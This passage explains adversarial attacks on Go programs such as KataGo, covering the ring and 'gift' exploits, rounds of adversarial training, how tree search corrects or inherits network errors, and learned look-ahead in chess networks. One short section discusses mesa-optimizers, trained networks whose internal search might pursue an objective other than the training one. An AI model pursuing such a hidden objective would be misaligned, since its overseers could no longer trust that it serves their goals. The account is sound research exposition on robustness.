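The adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed one such game. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four stones in one quadrant. KataGo surrounded the square, and any player would have given it up for dead. From move 74 the adversary slowly built a wall around KataGo's surrounding stones. By then those stones formed a ring, with the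 adversary's stones inside and outside it.

For more than 100 moves, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found it. At move 189 it became too late. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

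The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary's results against the patched version were nearly the same, with wins in 100% of games against no search and 95.7% against 4,096 visits. The bottom two rows of the table are less precise. With 50 games, an observed rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, so the difference between a million and ten million visits may be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Search lowers the adversary's win rate but doesn't bring it to zero, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

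The attack took a long time to become this effective. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, mostly by leading it to build one huge group with very few liberties. That method won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the adversary's usual method at around 270 million steps, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million of the run's 545 million steps. Someone who had stopped the run at 400 million could easily have concluded that search protected KataGo.

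Meanwhile the adversary got worse against an early, far weaker version of KataGo. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the weak version escaped the traps by accident rather than by detecting them better. When ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. A stronger player has learned not to waste moves like this, which left it more exposed to the attack.

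### Why losing to amateurs matters

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played both adversaries and won every game. The ring adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server over a month and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

The adversary loses to people whom KataGo beats, so it doesn't win by being good at Go. Its strategy gives the opponent most of the board for one chance at a huge capture, which is a bad trade against anyone who notices the threat. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't raise its win rate against KataGo, so it doesn't seem to win by looking further ahead.

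In the games against people, the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo. This is a conjecture, but an accurate model seems unlikely to turn such a weak strategy into a strong one.

The circle of wins is also evidence about self-play, because it includes novices and still existed after KataGo had played tens of millions of training games. Certain idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that in real games such as Go, such circles mostly disappear among highly skilled players.

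### Other programs and a human attacker

The ring attack is a general strategy, so people can learn it. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which was then the strongest bot available on the server and had no connection to the team. Pelrine also won after giving this bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, lost to the same attack at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

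The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, with its search still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent. Even so, a player of novice strength should win no games against programs at this level. Wu ran the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings and found that all three gave badly wrong evaluations. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore seem to share the weakness, and the adversary's win rates were probably low because nobody had tuned the attack to these programs.

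Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a copy of AlphaZero in *Approximate exploitability* (2022). As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method was similar: an attacker trained in the style of AlphaZero, used the victim's policy in its own search, and faced a victim whose search budget gradually grew. The attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits.

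It's unclear how good that victim was, because it had never played KataGo or a human. Estimates using three reference points range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly better than the best human. That uncertainty makes the result weaker than the one against KataGo, but the result makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to KataGo's code.

### Wu's explanation: liberties counted twice

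KataGo judges most groups very well but misjudges groups that form a ring. Its network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it, and information from further away takes several layers to arrive. Wu suggested in 2023 that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial sums along its stones, and that this method fails when the group closes into a loop.

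A simplified version shows how. Number the stones along a group and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. To keep things simple, assume no two stones share a liberty. In each layer, every stone passes on the number it last received plus its own liberties, so the number that stone $i$ receives is

$$r_i(t+1) = r_{i-1}(t) + \ell_{i-1}$$

where $t$ counts layers and every $r_i$ starts at zero. Take a straight row of four stones with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. The second stone receives 1, the third receives 1 + 0 = 1, and the fourth receives 1 + 2 = 3. The fourth stone adds its own liberty and gets 4, which is correct. The first stone has nobody behind it, so the sums stop growing once they have reached the end of the row.

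In a ring of 16 stones with three liberties in total, the sums travel once around in 16 layers, and every stone receives the correct total of 3. But the sums keep travelling because a ring has no end, so each stone has received 6 after 32 layers and 9 after 48. A group with three liberties is in serious danger, while a group with nine usually has plenty of time. A program that relied on this count would overestimate the ring's safety and could fail to defend it.

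To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which Wu points out is a more complicated calculation that uses more of the network's capacity. Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, one appears every few years and usually makes the Go news. Because the failure is so rare, training barely penalizes it, as with the shortcut of counting queens in chess.

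His main evidence comes from editing positions. The misjudgement went away when he changed a position so that KataGo's stones no longer formed a connected ring, even if they still surrounded the enemy group. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside it. KataGo also handles many other problems with liberties inside a group, as long as there is no large ring.

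Wang and colleagues made similar edits, in one case changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring without changing the best moves, the safety of any group or any liberty count, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference was strongest in a few channels (sets of values that cover the whole board) of one late layer.

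These edits are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but much weaker evidence for the double counting. A network could misjudge rings in other ways, and knowing which channels react doesn't reveal what they compute. Wu presents his account as a hypothesis. He said he was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason, even if the details turned out to be wrong.

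### Training on the attack

If scarce data is part of the problem, adding ring positions to the training data should help. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Two months after the first change, Wu reported that the network's judgment of many of these positions had shifted dramatically. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network with 32 visits.

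Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using another 1,155 V100 days. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested three defences more thoroughly. The researchers attacked later versions of KataGo, a version they had put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program with a different type of network. Each adversary used 600 visits.

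| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
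| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack works without a ring, by exploiting Go's rule against moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up an exchange in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The rule forbids that capture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. After the researchers told Wu about the attack, he found that older versions of KataGo misjudged such positions too, so the weakness is probably not a side effect of the training on rings.

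Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring adversary against the May network for another 293 V100 days. It learned to build a bigger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, took 9% as much compute as KataGo's.

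KataGo also began releasing networks with a larger design that May. The team didn't attack these, so its results don't show whether the larger networks resist attacks better.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training may have included too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained against attacks more systematically, starting from the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved victim. After nine rounds the victim could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, as long as it used at least 16 visits. But it had lost some of its ordinary strength, since the 2022 network won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

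The adversary from the ninth round, which the victim had not yet trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings. It rediscovered them and, with less than 5% of the victim's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

That fall to 4% could mean that the nine rounds made KataGo much safer whenever it searches a reasonable amount, or that this adversary learned a weak form of the attack and got stuck there. The ninth-round adversary's results support the second explanation, because it had never trained against more than 512 visits either and still won often at 65,536. The defence still helped at 4,096 visits, where the strongest attack won 59% of games, compared with 97% against the original network.

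For a human, all these rings are the same problem. The small group inside the ring varies in shape and size, but the defender can always capture it before losing the ring. An amateur who understands this can use it against any of the attacks. The network trained on thousands of examples and learned to handle the particular rings it had met, without learning the general rule. It did much worse here than the chess network that applied the knight's move correctly on boards with 15 knights.

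Defending against known attacks nevertheless took much less compute than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the search for new attacks is the bottleneck, and that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. This is possible, but the nine rounds gave little sign that new attacks were running out.

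### A network without convolutions

The third defence also tested Wu's hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets any patch exchange information with any other in a single layer, so information about a ring doesn't have to travel around it from stone to stone. When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

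The transformer trained only on its own self-play games. The researchers estimate that it played at roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, after further training, beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without that training, the adversary had never played a transformer before, but it still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

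Tseng and colleagues conclude from this that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, but a safer conclusion is that the weakness doesn't require convolution. KataGo's errors may still come from counting liberties twice, and a transformer could learn a similar count because it can also add up liberties in steps. The result doesn't undermine the part of Wu's account about scarce data. If large rings almost never matter in self-play, training does little to teach a network of any design how they work. The researchers also say that a much deeper transformer might do better. They mention ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, which resisted ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some.

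All the programs known to fail on rings probably trained by self-play or something close to it, and Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining cause of the failure. Self-play rarely produces an opponent that gives up most of the board to set up a ring, just as it rarely produced a slow runner for TiZero. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, some of which might discover such strategies early enough for the program to learn to counter them. They didn't try this in Go, and the transformer's results can't show whether self-play is the cause, because it was also trained that way.

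## What search adds at decision time, and what it inherits from the network

A tree search can correct its network's mistakes by looking further ahead, but it depends on that network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions where its simulated lines stop. A little search stopped KataGo from passing too early, while even ten million visits per move didn't reliably keep its ring-shaped groups of stones from being captured.

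### One round of tree search

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo both use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulated line of play goes through four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
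2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree and gives each legal move there a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position, which yields a probability for each move and a value estimate.
4. Back up. It returns along the line, adds one to the visit count of every move on it and includes the new value estimate in each move's average. The sign flips at every turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

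The score in the first step comes from the selection rule:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is a position and $a$ a move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the lines that have gone through $a$, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives the move before any search, known as its prior. $N(s)$ counts all visits to moves from $s$, $n(s,a)$ counts visits to $a$ alone, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits.

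Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves:

| Move | Visits | Average value | Prior | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.079 | 0.379 |
| B | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.393 |
| C | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.267 |

The next line goes through B, although A has the better average. If the network values the new position at 0.04, B's average drops to 0.24 and its score to 0.377, so the line after that goes through A. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits once its time is up.

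The first AlphaGo also played some of its lines out to the end of the game with a fast, crude policy. Silver and colleagues dropped this from AlphaGo Zero, whose search uses the network's value estimate unless a line reaches the end of the game, in which case it scores the position by the rules of Go.

### How much strength search adds

In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the network would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody played nearly that many games, but the full program is clearly far stronger.

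At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training games, 5 seconds allows about 20,000 simulations, so each doubling of search would add roughly 150 points, or somewhat more if the larger tournament network ran more slowly. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured about 200 points per doubling for the final version of their program, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. They concluded that the network's capacity limits the program's strength. A network that had already learned everything it could from search would gain little from more search.

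### Why looking ahead corrects a flawed estimate

It may seem odd that search helps at all when it ends each line with the estimate it is supposed to improve on. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a result from control theory, where it is usual to minimize cost instead of maximizing value. The lowest total cost that anyone can achieve from a state $x$ satisfies Bellman's equation:

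$$J^*(x) = \min_u \left\{ g(x,u) + \alpha J^*\big(f(x,u)\big) \right\}$$

Here $u$ is an action, $g(x,u)$ is its immediate cost, $f(x,u)$ is the state it leads to, and $\alpha \le 1$ is a discount factor that can make later costs count for less. If $J^*$ were known, choosing the minimizing action at each step would be optimal. In practice, training supplies only an estimate $\tilde{J}$. One-step lookahead replaces $J^*$ with $\tilde{J}$ on the right-hand side and takes the action that minimizes the resulting expression.

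Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting linear equation. Close to the solution, the new error is proportional to the square of the old one, so small errors shrink quickly. According to Bertsekas, the true cost of the one-step lookahead policy is exactly the result of one Newton step from $\tilde{J}$.

A small example shows this at work. Suppose a vehicle's distance $x$ from the centre of its lane doubles every second unless it steers, so that the next distance is $2x + u$, and each second costs $x^2 + u^2$. The lowest total cost has the form $Kx^2$, and Bellman's equation reduces to

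$$K = F(K) = \frac{4K}{1+K} + 1$$

with the solution $K^* = 2+\sqrt{5} \approx 4.24$. Say training produced an estimate of 3, which is 29% too low. At $K = 3$ the curve $F$ has height 4 and slope ¼, so the Newton step solves $K = 4 + (K-3)/4$ and arrives at 4.33. One-step lookahead with the same estimate steers by $u = -1.5x$, which halves the distance every second, and its true total cost is also $4.33x^2$. An estimate that was off by 29% has led to a policy that costs only 2.3% more than the best one.

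The table gives the extra cost for several estimates, with one and with two steps of lookahead.

| Estimate of $K$ (correct: 4.24) | Extra cost, one step | Extra cost, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 9% |

With an estimate of 0.5, the predicted penalty for leaving the lane is so low that the vehicle steers too weakly and drifts further and further away. Lookahead helps when the estimate is in the region from which Newton's method converges, which here means above 1. Adding a second step of lookahead raises the estimate from 0.5 to 2.33, which is inside that region, before the Newton step is applied. Bertsekas argues that longer lookahead enlarges the region in general. In finite problems with $\alpha < 1$, a long enough lookahead finds the best policy however bad the estimate is.

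The Newton-step explanation shows why search improves a good network so much, but I would be more careful about applying it to a network that is badly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that only the final choice of action is a Newton step. Each deeper level of lookahead just multiplies the worst error by the discount factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten levels cut that error to 35% of its size. But a win in Go counts the same however late it comes, so $\alpha = 1$ and this argument doesn't guarantee any reduction. To correct the network's errors in Go, search has to reach positions that the network judges correctly, or the end of the game.

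Bertsekas says that the stability part of his analysis may not be meaningful for games. Tree search also examines only some moves, whereas the equation requires a minimum over all of them. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) connects AlphaZero to multi-step lookahead more formally, but its authors know of no proof that AlphaZero converges.

### Good moves that search never tries

The prior lets a search ignore hundreds of bad moves, but it also makes the search ignore a good move if the network assigns that move a low probability. The selection rule determines how long the search ignores it.

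Suppose one favourite move has a prior close to 1 and has received nearly all the visits, so its bonus is about $c/\sqrt{N}$. Another move has prior $P$, no visits, and a starting value that is lower by $d$. The search first tries it when

$$c\,P\sqrt{N} > d + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $c = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 260 visits to the position. A prior of 0.001 takes about 12,000 visits, and 0.0001 takes about a million. When the prior is this small, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of visits needed by almost a hundred.

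One visit may not be enough, because it only returns the network's evaluation of the next position. If that evaluation is also too low, by the same 0.1, the search takes longer to return to the move because the bonus is now divided by a larger number. For the move with a prior of 0.0001, the second visit comes after about 4 million total visits and the tenth after about 100 million. A strong move whose benefit appears only several turns later may need many visits before its average value rises.

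The wait can also depend on who is ahead. AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a starting value of 0, which stands for an even game. If the favourite has a value of 0.8, then $d$ is 0.8, and a move with a prior of 0.01 waits for about 6,600 visits instead of 260. A player who is far ahead therefore examines fewer unusual moves of their own, and may miss the only defence against a trap. Other programs choose the starting value differently.

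In its training games, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the network's priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that it would sometimes try moves the network had given a low probability. It did not add noise further down the tree.

The best-known unlikely move is Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo in March 2016, the only game he won. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. With a prior that low, the search would hardly have considered the move before Lee played it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong on its reply, move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate collapsed only around move 87.

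The low prior, which people often emphasize when they tell this story, can explain only why AlphaGo didn't prepare for the move. When AlphaGo chose move 79, Lee's stone was already on the board, so every simulated line started from that position. Professionals later found replies that would have refuted Lee's move. AlphaGo missed them and still overestimated its chances for several moves, so its evaluation of the positions that followed must have been wrong as well.

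### Wrong values where the lines stop

Value estimates tend to be worst in unfamiliar positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested this on Connect Four, which a conventional program can solve exactly. They compared the value estimates of AlphaZero-style networks with the true results and found that the error rose steadily as positions became rarer. The rare positions were mostly the easier ones. They tend to come late in the game, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially as positions became rarer.

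In Connect Four, then, a network is least accurate in positions that a little exhaustive search would solve. This doesn't always hold in Go. In the ring attack, another case that self-play rarely covers, the capture can be more than 100 moves away.

Every simulated line that stops before the capture returns KataGo's mistaken estimate. Suppose KataGo examines 4,096 lines, and only 40 go far enough to show that the ring dies. If those 40 return a 0% chance of winning and the rest return 99%, the average is still 98%. The selection rule gradually moves visits towards the attacker's best replies, which eventually lowers the average, but by then KataGo may have used up its visits and moved.

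This fits the games Wang and colleagues studied, in which KataGo's confidence often stayed high until one move before the capture, when even a very short line of search reaches it. In the games it lost, KataGo's predictions were much worse than in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. In one game they swung back and forth for some 25 moves during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The adversary's predictions changed far more slowly. More search made KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately, but it often wasn't enough.

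Ladders are a more ordinary example. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group, the other keeps extending it by one stone, and the chase runs diagonally across the board. It usually ends at the edge with the group captured, but a stone already in its path can let the group escape. Beginners learn this in their first lessons and read a ladder 30 moves deep by following the diagonal.

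A tree search has to follow a ladder move by move. At each turn only one continuation keeps the ladder going, and some visits go to other moves. If 80% of the visits follow the ladder at every step, only $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.12%, are still on it after 30 moves, which is about two visits out of 1,600.

The networks don't fill this gap well. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero learned to understand ladders only late in its training. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned them slowly and never fully mastered them. After a test on 100 ladder positions, Facebook AI (2019) suggested that the program was probably learning by brute force and needed extra training for each extra length of ladder. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested several trained networks on 1,655,000 ladders from online games. A small component added to each frozen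 network had to predict from the network's internal values whether the group would escape. The paper concludes, as Tian and colleagues did, that programs of this family struggle to recognize ladders fully.

ELF OpenGo still beat top professionals, using about 80,000 simulations per move. Its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly in some of those games, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage. Such a weakness may do little harm against opponents who are trying to play good Go. KataGo addressed ladders by using hand-written code to mark the stones that a ladder can capture and giving the network this information as input.

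### Planning at test time

Go is only one task, and it is unusually demanding. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured the contribution of search in eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that must learn how actions change the situation. The table shows the median score when they allowed tree search only for certain purposes. A random policy scores 0% and the full program 100%.

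| What MuZero used tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of lookahead, in training only) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. In a second set of tests, searching at test time added only 7.4 percentage points. The two tasks that benefited strongly were 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright. In most of the other tasks, a program trained with search did not need to search at test time.

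This is hard to reconcile with Bertsekas's view that performance depends mainly on search during play and only secondarily on training. I think each view is right about different tasks. Search adds little if a network can learn nearly everything that search would find. Go is too complicated for a network to learn that much, at least with the networks researchers have tried.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in new situations. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, then ran it on mazes it had never seen. Search with the learned model of the game improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which they fell sharply. Search with the real game simulator helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they had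 also declined by the time search reached 3,125 simulations per move. The simulator removed errors in the model of the game but not those in the policy and value estimates.

One of their experiments suggests that examining every action is a poor remedy for neglected moves. They replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the priors and tries every action, and performance collapsed even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible actions and picking the one with the highest value estimate was substantially worse than following the policy without any search. Training rarely includes actions to which the policy assigns low probability, so the value estimates after them are poor, and a search that tries them all will often pick one whose value is overestimated. The priors that cause the search to neglect good moves also protect it from these bad estimates,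 so raising $c$ to make it explore more would expose it to more errors.

Hamrick and colleagues argue that search won't generalize well to a new situation if the policy and value estimates don't, and that if they do, it's unclear why search is needed. The second claim seems too strong to me, since an estimate can be good enough for Newton's step and still leave search a lot to improve. Their search budgets were also small by the standards of Go programs. The standard setting was 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task, and only some tests went higher, to 625 or 3,125.

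### Search that reaches the end

Search at decision time was decisive in poker. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Over 120,000 hands, it won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which is a very large margin at this level.

Libratus started from a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. Earlier programs rounded any other bet to the nearest size in their set and responded to that, which good players could exploit. In the later betting rounds, Libratus re-solved the rest of the hand with the actual bet amounts, a technique called subgame solving. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, one of the best earlier programs, its precomputed strategy alone roughly broke even, but with subgame solving it won by about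 6 big blinds per 100 hands.

The solver calculated to the end of the hand, where the rules determine who gets the money, so it didn't need a network to judge unfinished positions. It did inherit the prepared strategy's estimates of what each of the opponent's possible hands was worth, and it avoided offering the opponent more than that. Without this limit, a plan that is best against the hands the opponent probably holds may be easy to exploit if the opponent holds a different one. If the estimates were wrong, the solver was less protected against exploitation.

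Wang and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimization, the family of methods behind this result, as a possible way to make game programs more robust, although it is difficult to apply to games with as many positions as Go. Programs can calculate parts of a Go board exactly. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses programs that prove whether a particular group can survive. A proof doesn't depend on how familiar the shape is, so it can also be used to check a network's judgement. AlphaZero-like programs have failed to give a definitive answer to at least one notoriously hard problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*.

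### When search repairs brittleness

Search needs a correct model of what each action leads to. In board games the rules provide one, and in Hamrick's mazes search worked better with the simulator than with the learned model. Bertsekas points out that in control problems lookahead can adapt to changing conditions, provided the model is re-estimated as they change.

Search in a game has to model the opponent, and KataGo's search models one who chooses moves much as KataGo would. Its network gives low priors to an attacker's strange moves, so the search may explore little of the line that matters most.

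The search must also reach the evidence that a move is bad, which explains why the two attacks fared so differently. The refutation of an early pass is one move away, and the network doesn't need to evaluate it because the rules settle the result. With a ring, the refutation may be dozens of moves away, beyond positions that the network scores as safely won.

The search budget has to cover that distance, and the amount needed can vary greatly between positions. The program can't easily estimate how much search it needs, because the natural warning sign is a low or uncertain value estimate, and KataGo's estimate stayed high while its rings of stones were in danger.

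## Networks and language models that have learned to search

KataGo's search is a program that people wrote, separate from the network, so the policy and the search are easy to distinguish. They are harder to distinguish if a network looks ahead within a single pass, or if a language model tries several approaches in writing before it answers. In both cases the system learned to search during training, so its search may have the weaknesses of other learned behaviour.

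### Why training might produce a search

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, without prescribing how the network should compute them. Stored responses are good enough for many tasks, but for others the easiest way to get good outputs may be for the network to run a search itself. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, because it searches through possible weights, and they call a trained network that runs its own optimization a mesa-optimizer.

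"Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that training may select for search because search generalizes better. Suppose, for illustration, that training can make 1,000 useful adjustments to a network. If the task contains 10 kinds of situation, each kind can have 100 adjustments of its own. If it contains 10,000 kinds, there is only one adjustment for every ten kinds. A search routine that takes 500 adjustments to build would help with every kind, including some that never came up in training. Training should therefore favour search when the task is varied and stored responses when it is narrow.

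Hubinger and his co-authors worried that the network's search might pursue a different objective from the one used in training. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, thought that current networks were unlikely to perform powerful internal search because of their design. Search needs repetition and branching, while a typical network has a fixed number of layers and no loops. He thought search was more plausible across several passes, if each pass could store information for the next one to use.

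### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed its tree search and studied only the network, which is rated above 2,600 on Lichess with one pass per move. The network is a 15-layer transformer. Each layer has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information the network stores at each square and layer.

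They used puzzles with a single best line: a winning move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. They discarded any that a weaker version of the network got right, to exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb could solve. They also discarded any that the full network got wrong. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained.

Their main method, activation patching, needs two runs of the network, one on the puzzle and one on a slightly altered board, perhaps with a pawn added, where the winning move no longer works. The researchers copy the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, that square held information the network needed.

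The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers expected large effects from the altered square and the square where the first move lands. Apart from these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

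Jenner and colleagues also found a connection in layer 12 that carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the follow-up move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

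The patching results are the strongest evidence here, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses. But the researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they tested for a single line of play, whereas a search compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers alternative lines and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead. Its look-ahead varies strongly with the position.

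Leela's network is another case of distilling search, because it was trained on records of an earlier network's tree searches. Its look-ahead shows that a network can learn some of the search procedure as well as the results, but it does not show that look-ahead would develop without a search to learn from.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela's learned look-ahead can find the right move without affecting the move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage, which shows the move it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601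 that the network solved.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose, so a search one move deep would usually have corrected the mistake.

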